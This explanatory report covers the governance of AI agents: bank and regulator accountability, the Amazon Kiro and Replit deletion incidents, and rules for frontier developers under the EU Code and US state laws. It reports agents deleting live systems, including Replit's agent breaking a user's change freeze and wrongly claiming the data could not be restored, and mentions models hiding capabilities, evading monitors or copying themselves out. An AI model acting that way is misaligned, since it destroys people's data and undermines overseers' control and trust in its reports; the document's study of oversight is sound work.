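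Customers set the controls on their own agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate FCA guidance for consumers, suggesting they can approve each transaction or let the agent work within limits they set in advance. The bank can refuse a payment, but it cannot lower a limit that exists only in another company's app. Someone at the bank needs to own the rule on which agents' instructions it accepts, and the team that loses business when the bank refuses payments should not be the only one to judge that rule.

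The company that supplies the personal agent may also need the FCA's authorisation. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". An app that only explains credit cards might later start applying for them, and its owner would then have to check whether it had become a regulated business.

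### When an agent acts and an executive answers

According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), the FCA's position is that senior managers answer for the models in their area. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators have to show that a manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, so she is not liable for every mistake an agent makes.

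If the card-limit agent lent to 4,000 people who could not afford to repay, the regulator would probably ask what the head of the card business knew when she approved the £1,000 limit, what reports she received afterwards and how soon she acted on them. She could not defend herself by saying that the agent had made the decision, just as she could not blame a junior employee for following a bad policy she had approved. She can ask an employee why he approved a loan, but an agent's explanation of its decision may not match what produced the decision. She therefore needs records of the information the agent used and the actions it took.

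She may also lack control over the agent. PA Consulting points out that the executive who answers for a customer's outcome may not own the AI platform, its configuration or its monitoring. PA calls this danger "accountability losing contact with execution" and warns that governance committees may receive overly positive reports. Consultancies sell help with such problems, but banks have had similar problems without AI. Directors at HBOS, for example, often heard a view that the risk staff and the divisions had already agreed on.

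If the head of the card business answers for the agent, she should be able to order the platform team to pause it. If the bank does not want to give her that power, it should name a second executive who answers for the platform and write down which of them decides when they disagree. Otherwise each could plausibly say the other was in charge, like the two co-heads of Prime Services at Credit Suisse.

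The FCA's Mills Review of AI in finance concluded that the existing rules are a strong foundation. But according to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review also predicts that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty will come under increasing pressure as AI systems begin to act for firms and consumers. The review recommends adapting the rules in a "disciplined and progressive" way.

### The US guidance on models leaves agents out

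US banks have had detailed guidance on models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7. It covered the risk that a bank loses money by relying on a wrong or misused model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also issued.

A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. It applies to quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, including AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

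If a US bank ran the card-limit agent, the guidance would cover the credit-scoring model that the agent consults. It would not cover the agent itself, which might misread the customer's income before running the model, or the code that refuses any increase above the agent's limit. So the bank could fully validate the scoring model without anyone testing the agent or that code.

For systems outside its scope, the guidance says a bank's own risk management practices should determine the controls. An opinion article in American Banker criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies planned to soon request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

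Leaving agents out of the guidance can reasonably be defended. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, and detailed rules for the agents of April 2026 might not have lasted one. But banks have to decide now how to control their agents, and *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European regulators were already scrutinising those agents by October. A US bank may therefore have to defend its controls to an examiner without knowing what standard the examiner will apply.

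The guidance is also weak for the models it does cover. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act against a violation of the law or an unsafe practice.

A bank could choose to use the guidance for agents anyway, but it would have to fill several gaps.

| Function | What the guidance says about ordinary models | What a bank must decide for an agent |
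|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Users should understand the model's limitations and give feedback | Who may give the agent a new tool or change its instructions |
| Risk and compliance | Objective experts should challenge the model and be able to get it changed | How to test an agent that may answer the same request differently each time |
| Internal audit | Auditors evaluate whether model risk management is rigorous, and generally do not repeat validation | Whether to audit agents if no one has validated them |
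| Board | The section on roles and responsibilities does not mention it | How much the agent may decide without a person |

The most useful idea in the guidance is "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. Group Risk at HBOS would have failed the last requirement. A bank could apply all three to the people who review its AI agents without waiting for the agencies.

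The guidance is less strict about which department these people work in. It says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the structure of the risk function. This is sensible up to a point, since a skilled reviewer in the business can be better than an unskilled one in the risk department. But a bank in a hurry could use this wording to justify letting an agent's developers approve their own work. The guidance warns about conflicts of interest between development and validation groups but leaves the bank to resolve them.

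In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on broader proposed guidelines for AI risk, which cover agents explicitly. They would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI, assess the risk of each use, and control changes after launch. Much would depend on the risk assessments, and a business unit that wants to launch quickly has a reason to rate its own agent as low risk. Someone in the second line should therefore have to agree to the rating.

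### Why periodic validation fits agents badly

Validation means checking whether a model works as expected and where it is unreliable. For example, developers might build a credit-scoring model using loans from 2018 to 2022, and validators might then test it on loans from 2023. If the model predicted that 3% of these borrowers would default and 8% did, the validators would send it back. Once they approve the model, the bank usually leaves it unchanged for some time and monitors its predictions. In the 2011 guidance, supervisors asked banks to review each model at least once a year.

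An agent can change much more often than that. Suppose the validators approve the card-limit agent in January. In February the card business edits the agent's prompt, the written instructions it follows, to make it friendlier. In April the supplier replaces the agent's AI model with a newer one. In June an engineer connects the agent to a tool that can also extend loan repayments. The validation report from January no longer describes the agent the bank is using.

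These changes can affect one another. The new model might apply "be as helpful as you can" more generously than the old one did, and approve more increases. A check of the friendlier prompt in February could not have found this, because the bank did not have the new model yet.

The problem is harder when the model comes from a supplier. The Federal Reserve recognises in its guidance that a bank may not receive a supplier's code or data, but still expects the bank to understand how an outside model works and to monitor its performance. With an agent, the bank may not know when the supplier has changed the model. The bank can write a notice period for changes into the contract and ask to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

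An agent's work is also harder to check for correctness than a scoring model's. The bank can eventually compare a model's score with what borrowers did, but an agent takes a series of actions, some of which may be harmful even though it completed its task. Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal and create a weakness that staff struggle to spot at the time. The problem can grow as the agent keeps working.

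Finding rare errors takes a lot of testing. If a bank runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no serious errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could still make up to ten serious errors a day. The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that nobody changes the agent afterwards.

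The US guidance lets the timing of validation depend on how often a model changes, and recommends extra analysis when a bank uses a model for a new purpose. These principles would suit agents fairly well if banks tested after each important change as well as on fixed dates.

The card business could run the same set of test requests whenever anyone changes the prompt, the tools or the underlying model. The second line would choose some of the tests, decide how many failures block the change, and say which changes need a full review. Connecting a new tool should nearly always need one, because it lets the agent do something the validators never considered. Internal audit could then compare the list of changes with the list of tests to find changes that nobody tested. As with algorithmic trading, the bank should not let staff avoid a full review by splitting a large change into small ones.

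### Is a person's approval a real control?

Many firms want a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action before the agent takes it. In May 2026 officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned how much this achieves and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Speakers at a Bloomberg event later that year stressed that it is important to keep a person involved, although Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, asks how long that will last.

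The main argument for approval is that it can stop an error before it does harm, whereas a named executive's accountability mostly takes effect after a loss. An experienced lender might also notice something that no limit covers, such as a message suggesting that someone is pressing the customer to borrow. And if staff stop making lending decisions, the bank may eventually have nobody who can tell when the agent is wrong.

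The argument against approval is largely about volume. If the card-limit agent handles 10,000 requests a day and a person spends two minutes on each, the bank needs about 44 full-time approvers, and the agent saves it little. If the bank employs only five, each request gets less than 14 seconds. An approver with so little time may click through the requests, as the Citigroup trader did with the warnings, or just trust the agent's own summary.

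Approval can even weaken accountability. If a junior employee clicked "approve", the executive who designed an impossible job can blame him for the loss.

To test whether approvals work, the second line could add 100 requests that approvers should reject to their normal queue, without identifying them, and make sure the software never carries them out. If the approvers reject 95, approval is a real control, but if they reject only 40, the bank should not rely on it, even if every approval is signed. The test should run during a normal day's workload, because people who know they are being watched will read more carefully.

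A bank needs both accountability and some human approval. The officials are probably right that having a person approve every action cannot make an agent safe. But Credit Suisse had rules that made the business responsible for Archegos's limits, and those rules did not stop any trades. For most small card-limit increases, a hard limit and an automatic pause would protect the bank better than a hurried approver. The bank should reserve human approval for decisions that are hard to reverse and few enough to consider properly, and give the approver the original records as well as the agent's summary.

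### US supervisors' reliance on internal auditors

US supervisors are relying more on the work of banks' internal auditors. Risk managers warn that auditors are taking the place of supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*).

It makes sense for supervisors to rely on internal auditors to some extent, because the auditors are in the bank all year and know its systems, while supervisors have limited staff and many banks to examine. Having both test the same repair is wasteful. Arndorfer and Minto wanted supervisors and internal auditors to be in regular contact for similar reasons. A supervisor's interest can also give the auditors more influence. Credit Suisse's managers had not fixed the problems behind the "C-" audit when Archegos defaulted, and they might have moved faster if a supervisor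 had been waiting for the auditors to confirm the repair.

This is risky because the auditors' opinion then has consequences outside the bank. Suppose a supervisor orders a bank to improve the logs of its card-limit agent, and agrees to close the matter when internal audit confirms that the logs work. Managers then have more reason to dispute a bad finding. The board, which the auditors report to, may also want the matter closed. Staff may be less open with the auditors, which was also a risk of Arndorfer and Minto's fourth line.

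The supervisor's requests to confirm repairs could also take up much of the auditors' time, leaving them less time to look for risks that nobody has raised yet.

An AI agent could go untested even if everyone does what the US guidance describes. The guidance does not cover agents, so the validators may leave the agent out. Auditors generally do not repeat the validators' tests, and the supervisor may rely on the auditors.

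The auditors can keep their independence if supervisors use their work as evidence and continue to examine banks themselves, as the IMF advised FINMA to do. A supervisor could repeat an unannounced sample of each bank's audits every year, and rely less on the auditors if the results often differ. Before relying on an audit of an agent, the supervisor should check that the auditors tested what the agent did, because a team used to reviewing documents might only have confirmed that the bank had a policy.

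## Amazon's coding agent: who answers for an agent's permissions

Bank supervisors expect someone outside the business to challenge an agent's limits, but most other companies decide for themselves whether anyone does this. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a service interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division. Amazon blamed a person's access settings, while some of its employees blamed engineers for letting the agent work unsupervised.

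### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Kiro writes code and can change running systems. Amazon released it in July 2025, sells it to customers and encourages its own engineers to use it. The failed service was Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending. Amazon said the failure affected one of its 39 regions, which are separate groups of data centres, and Reuters reported that the region was in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the failure.

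The Financial Times first reported the incident on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's account, they said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called the event brief but did not say how long it lasted.

Amazon accepts that its engineers were using an AI tool, though it called this a coincidence. It had several controls that could have stopped the deletion:

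- Kiro's own requests: by default, the agent asks its user for permission before it takes any action. Users can change which actions it may take.
- A second person's approval: according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs two people to sign off a change.
- The engineer's role: in AWS, a role is a named set of permissions. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, whose role was broader than Amazon expected.

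There was no second approval because the system did not require one. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* says that Amazon treats an AI tool as part of the person using it, and that these engineers did not need anyone else's consent. The engineer may have switched off Kiro's own requests for approval, or may have approved the deletion without understanding it. Amazon's statement does not settle which of these happened, and the two mistakes need different remedies.

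Amazon then required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack points out that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A teammate with the same deadline might be a weak reviewer, as the division heads at HBOS were when they approved each other's loans.

### Whose control failed?

Amazon mainly argues that a misconfigured role can cause the same damage with any tool, or with none. The argument is incomplete but correct, since a narrower role would have prevented both the engineer and the agent from deleting the environment. Ordinary software also causes outages. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that AWS blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat and Venmo.

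But a role that is safe for a person may be unsafe for an agent. When a company gives an experienced engineer broad access, it relies partly on her judgement. She could delete a live service to repair a small fault, but she would probably look for another way first. Kiro received an engineer's access without anyone showing that it had an engineer's judgement. Amazon is right that the accident could have happened without AI, but that doesn't mean it was as likely to happen without AI.

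A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". Others pointed to pressure from management. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a memo, sent a few weeks before the interruption, in which two senior vice presidents made Kiro the recommended tool and said Amazon did not plan to support more third-party tools. Engadget reports that leaders also set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely.

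Each explanation names a different control and therefore a different owner.

| Explanation | Control that failed | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer had too much access | Limits on the role | Whoever granted the role, or the engineer who used it |
| The agent worked without supervision | Approval before a destructive change | The team running the service, and the Kiro team if the agent's settings were too loose |
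| Leaders pushed staff to use the agent | Rules on where staff may use it | The executives who set the adoption goal |

All three explanations could be true. The evidence for the third is the weakest, because no one has shown that the goal led this engineer to use Kiro for this task. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation, while the employees who disagreed were anonymous. Amazon could have just corrected one role, but it added a second person's review, which suggests that it did not think the role was the whole problem.

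Calling the incident "user error" still leaves it unclear who owned the permissions. An engineer might use a role that an administrator set up years earlier for another job. If someone had expanded the role's permissions for a temporary task and never reduced them again, Amazon would have had the same problem as Credit Suisse, whose exceptions for Archegos outlasted the reasons for them.

Corey Quinn, a writer who follows AWS closely, criticised the company's tone. In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), he argues that a healthy engineering culture would accept that the tool contributed and explain what the company was changing. Amazon did announce a change but denied that AI was a cause. The denial matters because a company that records an accident as an access problem may never review the agent.

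### Who records the cause

The employees said AI tools had been involved in a second disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. That is a fair correction to a report about AWS, but anyone assessing how Amazon as a whole uses agents would still want to count both events.

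A similar argument followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, including six hours when customers could not check out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved code written by AI.

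Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of Amazon's website infrastructure, wrote to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures were due to last 90 days and covered about 335 systems. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

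Treadwell was also one of the two executives who had signed the Kiro memo. He should not have the last word on whether a tool he promoted caused an outage, although it is normal for one manager to be responsible for both speed and reliability, and this can make him more careful. The deleted reference may have been an honest correction to a draft. An independent risk function could have settled the matter by keeping its own record of the suggested causes, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

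### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent writes software from customers' descriptions, and Replit hosts the finished product. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it then deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent wrote that he could not restore the data, but he did.

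Lemkin had set his rule only as a text instruction, which an agent usually follows but the software does not enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said a deletion like this should never be possible. The company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

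Replit and Lemkin shared the controls. Lemkin chose to put real records in an experimental application and could have kept a copy elsewhere. But Replit ran both the agent and the database, so only Replit could place a technical barrier between them for every customer. Amazon, by contrast, was both vendor and deployer of Kiro, so it could change the agent, the engineer's role and the approval rule without negotiating with anyone outside the company.

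### What only the vendor or the deployer can fix

A vendor controls its product's default settings. It can make the agent ask before deleting anything, and decide whether users may turn those requests off. It can also give the agent an identity separate from its user's, so that the logs show which of them made a change. A customer can choose not to trust an agent that misreports whether data is recoverable, but can't fix the agent.

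The deployer decides which systems the agent can reach, what role it gets, who approves its changes and where the backups are. A vendor usually doesn't know which of a customer's databases is irreplaceable, and it can't stop the customer from setting an adoption goal or giving reviewers too little time. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who said people were coming to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

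Nolan's main example shows what can go wrong on the deployer's side. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake he had made on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as safe to delete, and it erased years of course data. Users can set Claude Code to ask for approval before chosen actions, but Grigorev had let the agent both make and carry out the changes. He accepted that he had relied on it too much, and recovered the data with help from AWS support.

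On 1 December 2026, AWS expanded the vendor's part in controlling agents by announcing a preview of Greenlight, a service that turns a customer's written rules into limits the customer's agents cannot break. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that the service uses mathematical proof to check that an agent will stay within the rules, which AWS says makes repeated testing unnecessary. *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026) cautions that a rule may still be wrong even if it is enforced every time.

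If a customer writes the rule "never delete a production database", enforcing it depends on correct labels for which databases are in production. If one is labelled wrongly, as Grigorev's setup effectively did, the agent can delete it without triggering the rule. Greenlight also starts with some standard rules, including one against privilege escalation (gaining permissions one was not given). Kiro did not need any extra permissions, because the engineer's role already allowed the deletion.

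AWS also announced a separate identity for each agent, on the principle that an agent should have no more access than the person it works for. This would make an agent's actions easier to trace, but would not have prevented the Cost Explorer interruption, since Kiro had the same access as the engineer. As KBY Technologies warns, an agent working under a broad role can do everything the role allows, whatever its identity. The deployer therefore needs to base an agent's permissions on its task. An agent repairing a cost report might need to restart a program and read its logs, but it probably doesn't need to delete the whole environment.

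### How Singapore divides the duties

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched voluntary guidance for companies that deploy agents, developed by its Infocomm Media Development Authority, or IMDA (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version, 1.5, is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in May and updated in June.

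The framework divides the work as follows:

- Leaders set the goals, decide what the organisation may use agents for and choose the overall approach to governance.
- Product teams design the agent and its controls, test them and monitor the agent after launch.
- Security teams set minimum protections and test agents for weaknesses.
- Users follow the organisation's rules and use the agent responsibly.
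- Outside vendors take on duties that the deployer should make clear in its contracts. If a vendor's product lacks a control that the deployer needs, the deployer should look elsewhere or use the agent for less.

The framework distinguishes people who deal with an agent, such as customers, from staff who use one in their own work. According to Conventus Law, the first group mainly needs to know about the agent and its limitations and to have a person to contact, while the second needs training. The engineer using Kiro was in the second group. Training might have made the engineer more cautious, but it would not have reduced the role's permissions.

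The division works differently in the two incidents.

| Group | Kiro at Amazon | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Could have excluded live systems from the push to use Kiro | Lemkin alone decided to use real records |
| Product teams | The Kiro team and the service's team could each have required approval for deletions | Replit's team could have separated test and live databases |
| Security teams | Could have found the broad role | Replit's team could have tested whether the agent obeyed a freeze |
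| Users | The engineer could have limited what Kiro did alone | Lemkin gave an instruction, but could not enforce it |
| Vendors | Amazon supplied the agent to itself | Replit controlled the agent and the hosting |

The framework gives a fairly clear answer for Replit. Lemkin could not enforce his freeze, so he should have used the agent only with data he could accept losing, and Replit should have built the missing barrier. But the framework is written for organisations, and a person working alone has to be leader, product team, security team and user at once.

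At Amazon it is less clear who answers for the agent's permissions, because two product teams were involved. The Kiro team could reasonably say that its agent asks for permission by default, and the Cost Explorer team could expect an Amazon tool to be safe on Amazon's systems. With an outside vendor, a contract might have forced the two sides to discuss who blocks deletions. Two teams in one company can easily skip that discussion, so Amazon would need a written agreement between them.

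IMDA also advises that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Kiro would have met this condition too. The framework's recommendation of human approval for actions that are hard to reverse is more useful, because it would apply even when the agent and the engineer both have permission to delete.

None of the five groups has the job of an internal auditor. The security team comes closest to a second line, but it also sets some of the protections it tests. A company could divide responsibilities exactly this way without giving anyone outside the launch the power to stop the launch.

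### What an independent challenger could have caught

A challenger at Amazon could have asked for a list of every role that let an agent delete a live system, and required each role's owner to justify that permission. The list should have included the Cost Explorer role, and she could have asked for it without predicting that Kiro would delete this environment. Amazon has far too many engineers for one team to review every permission, but a search limited to deletions in production would be much shorter.

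She could also have tested the controls together by creating a minor fault in a copy of Cost Explorer, giving Kiro the engineer's role and checking whether anything stopped it from deleting the environment. Separate tests, like Citigroup's, could have missed the gap, because Kiro asks for permission by default and the role worked as configured.

The adoption goal also needed a challenge. A goal of 80% weekly use counts an engineer who asks Kiro to write a test the same as one who lets it change a live service. The challenger could have asked leaders to exclude live systems from the goal until the approval rule worked. She would have needed enough standing to win that argument against two senior vice presidents.

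Lemkin had no colleague to challenge him, and the same is true of many people and small firms that use coding agents, so the vendor has to provide the challenge. A reviewer outside Replit's product team could have told the agent to change nothing, then given it a task likely to lead it to alter a test copy of the database. A single deletion would have shown that nothing enforced the freeze.

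## Rules for AI developers: Schuett's proposal, the EU Code and US state laws

Amazon could decide whether anyone independent challenged Kiro's permissions, but companies that train the most advanced AI models now have somewhat less freedom. In 2022 Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines model. An EU code of practice set out a similar division of duties in July 2025, and California, New York and Illinois now have laws that touch on developers' internal governance.

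### Schuett's scheme for AI companies

In Schuett's proposal, the first line is the people who do research and build products. At a small lab, a project's lead researcher manages its risks, and at a large technology company, the manager of an AI product does so. Above them are mid-level managers and then the executive in charge of research or product development, who has final responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between executives, because each may then feel less responsible.

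The second line consists of the risk, legal and compliance teams, and the chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process. In 2022 most big technology companies already had risk teams, but these worried more about lawsuits and bad publicity than about harm to society. Schuett would widen their duties instead of creating a separate AI risk team, since two teams could each leave a risk to the other. Smaller labs usually had no risk team, so they would have to set one up or give the work to people in other teams.

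Internal audit is the third line. Most big technology companies would need to teach their auditors about AI, while smaller labs would need to hire or appoint auditors for the first time.

Schuett also suggests that companies generally avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A better reason is that safety researchers often build the safeguards, so they would be challenging their own work. But a safety researcher may be the only person outside the product team who can tell whether a test of a model is any good, and a lab that relied on lawyers to challenge its engineers would have the skills gap that Arndorfer and Minto found in banks. A lab could move a few safety researchers permanently to the chief risk officer's team and leave the rest to build safeguards.

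### Three arguments for the model

Schuett first argues that the three lines model could help companies find risks that nobody is managing. He cites a public database of AI incidents that includes moderate and severe cases, but concedes that no public data show how many of them came from gaps in responsibility, so such gaps may be rare or minor. HBOS also weakens the argument, because the bank had three lines and still had a gap in loan checks between two of them. Under the model, auditors are supposed to look for gaps, but they can miss one.

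He also argues that auditors can find safeguards that look good on paper but do not work, and he considers this one of the best reasons to adopt the model. He would not rely on the care developers may already take when the stakes are high, because a company can prepare carefully for an obvious danger and still miss a simple human error or a deliberate attempt to get around a rule.

The third argument is that the board's non-executive directors need someone inside the company who reports to them independently, because they work part-time and depend on executives for information. Outside auditors could provide some of this reporting, but they may lack context, the company may not want to show them secret research, and they usually assess the company only at a single point in time.

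Schuett admits that the evidence is thin and that his case rests largely on what seems plausible. Even good evidence from banks might not apply to AI companies, because they focus on research and their products can cause a wider range of harm.

### The case for internal auditors

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) looked more closely at the third line. Judging from public information, he thought that no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. A chief risk officer would tell the board how much risk the company was running, and a head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that report.

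If a lab's tests suggest that a new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, the auditors could ask whether the lab left out an important test and whether the result would hold outside the test environment. They could also ask whether the people who built the model judged the result themselves, and whether the model might have hidden what it could do.

Schuett also proposes that auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Some frameworks commit the developer to pause if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause is expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors who attend meetings and interview staff may discover that this incentive influenced the decision, even when the paperwork does not show it.

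Schuett suggests that internal auditors oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. This could prevent a bad release, but it would blur the boundary between the second and third lines. The work is mostly second-line, and the auditors might later have to judge a decision they had influenced. A lab with a weak risk team would be tempted to rely on its auditors in this way.

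Schuett acknowledges that an internal audit function could delay releases by weeks or months, and that few people understand both AI and auditing. Senior managers could also influence the auditors informally. He recommends using outside auditors to complement internal audit. He also argues that developers should not be left to "grade their own homework", so the law may eventually have to require internal audit. The EU's AI Act did not require it, but he notes that the code of practice, then being drafted, might.

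### The four roles in the EU Code

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping with biological weapons or people losing control of it. Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the work on systemic risk into four roles.

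| Role in the Code | Who may hold it | Closest part of the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the developer manages risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | The board |
| Ownership of the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research, products or similar work, with duties passed down to their managers | First line |
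| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
| Assurance to the board or independent body | A head of internal audit, a sub-committee or another relevant party, with support from internal audit or an equivalent | Third line |

The Code expressly separates only one pair of roles. The executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create systemic risk, so the head of research cannot also be the chief risk officer. Small and medium-sized companies need only assign monitoring to one of their executives, without this restriction.

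There is no equally explicit rule for assurance. The examples suggest that someone independent should provide it, but a developer could arguably appoint a person who had helped design its safeguards. By contrast, the IIA requires internal audit to be independent of management in every version of its model.

The support and monitoring role also differs from the second line in banks. Its description includes supporting, monitoring and conducting risk assessments, but does not mention challenge. Samwald and colleagues mention challenge in a separate measure, as one example of a healthy risk culture. A chief risk officer who conducts the risk assessment also needs someone else to question it. The Code partly provides for this by requiring developers to have outside experts test new models, unless a model is similar to a safe one or the developer cannot find qualified testers.

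Ownership is looser under the Code than in Schuett's scheme, because several executives can share it. Sharing may be the best option for a developer with separate heads of research and products, but the developer should write down which of them is responsible for an agent that both departments use.

Developers must also give the people in all four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters more at an AI developer than at a bank. A risk officer who suspects that an agent can evade its monitor may need thousands of test runs to find out, and the research department may want the same computers for training.

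A developer that assigns all four roles as the Code describes is presumed to have defined its responsibilities properly. It may instead choose another arrangement and justify it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter as a whole went far beyond industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough developers adopted it.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

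The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code, but those that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply. The Commission gained its main powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

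These powers enforce the Act, not the Code. If a signatory left the assurance role empty, the Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in its legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The empty role would be evidence of that failure, and the developer would lose the benefit of the presumption. A developer that fills all four roles could still be fined, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Samwald and colleagues.

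### Agents that never leave the developer

A developer might run its most powerful agents only inside the company, for example an agent that edits the code for training new models. The Code partly covers such an agent. Its definition of "use" includes use by the developer, and signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They must also guard against a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging the training of another model.

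The Code is weaker on timing. A developer must complete a full risk assessment and send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. Before then, the Code requires only lighter tests at points the developer chooses. The developer could therefore use a new model internally for months before the AI Office received a report. The report would have to describe how the developer had used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

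Signatories must report serious incidents whether or not they are releasing a model. The deadline runs from when they learn that their model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The Code also covers only models, not the systems built around them. Assessors should consider which tools a model can use, but the Code has no rule on who may let an ordinary coding agent delete a database. An accident like the one at Cost Explorer would probably be far too small to count as a systemic risk, so the developer would have to choose to extend the four roles to everyday permissions.

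### The three state laws

The laws in California, New York and Illinois follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They target catastrophic risks, which California and Illinois define as risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

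| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Internal governance | Publish a framework that describes it, and follow the framework | Publish a safety framework | The same as California |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
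| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois dates and notes that neither of the other two laws requires an outside audit.

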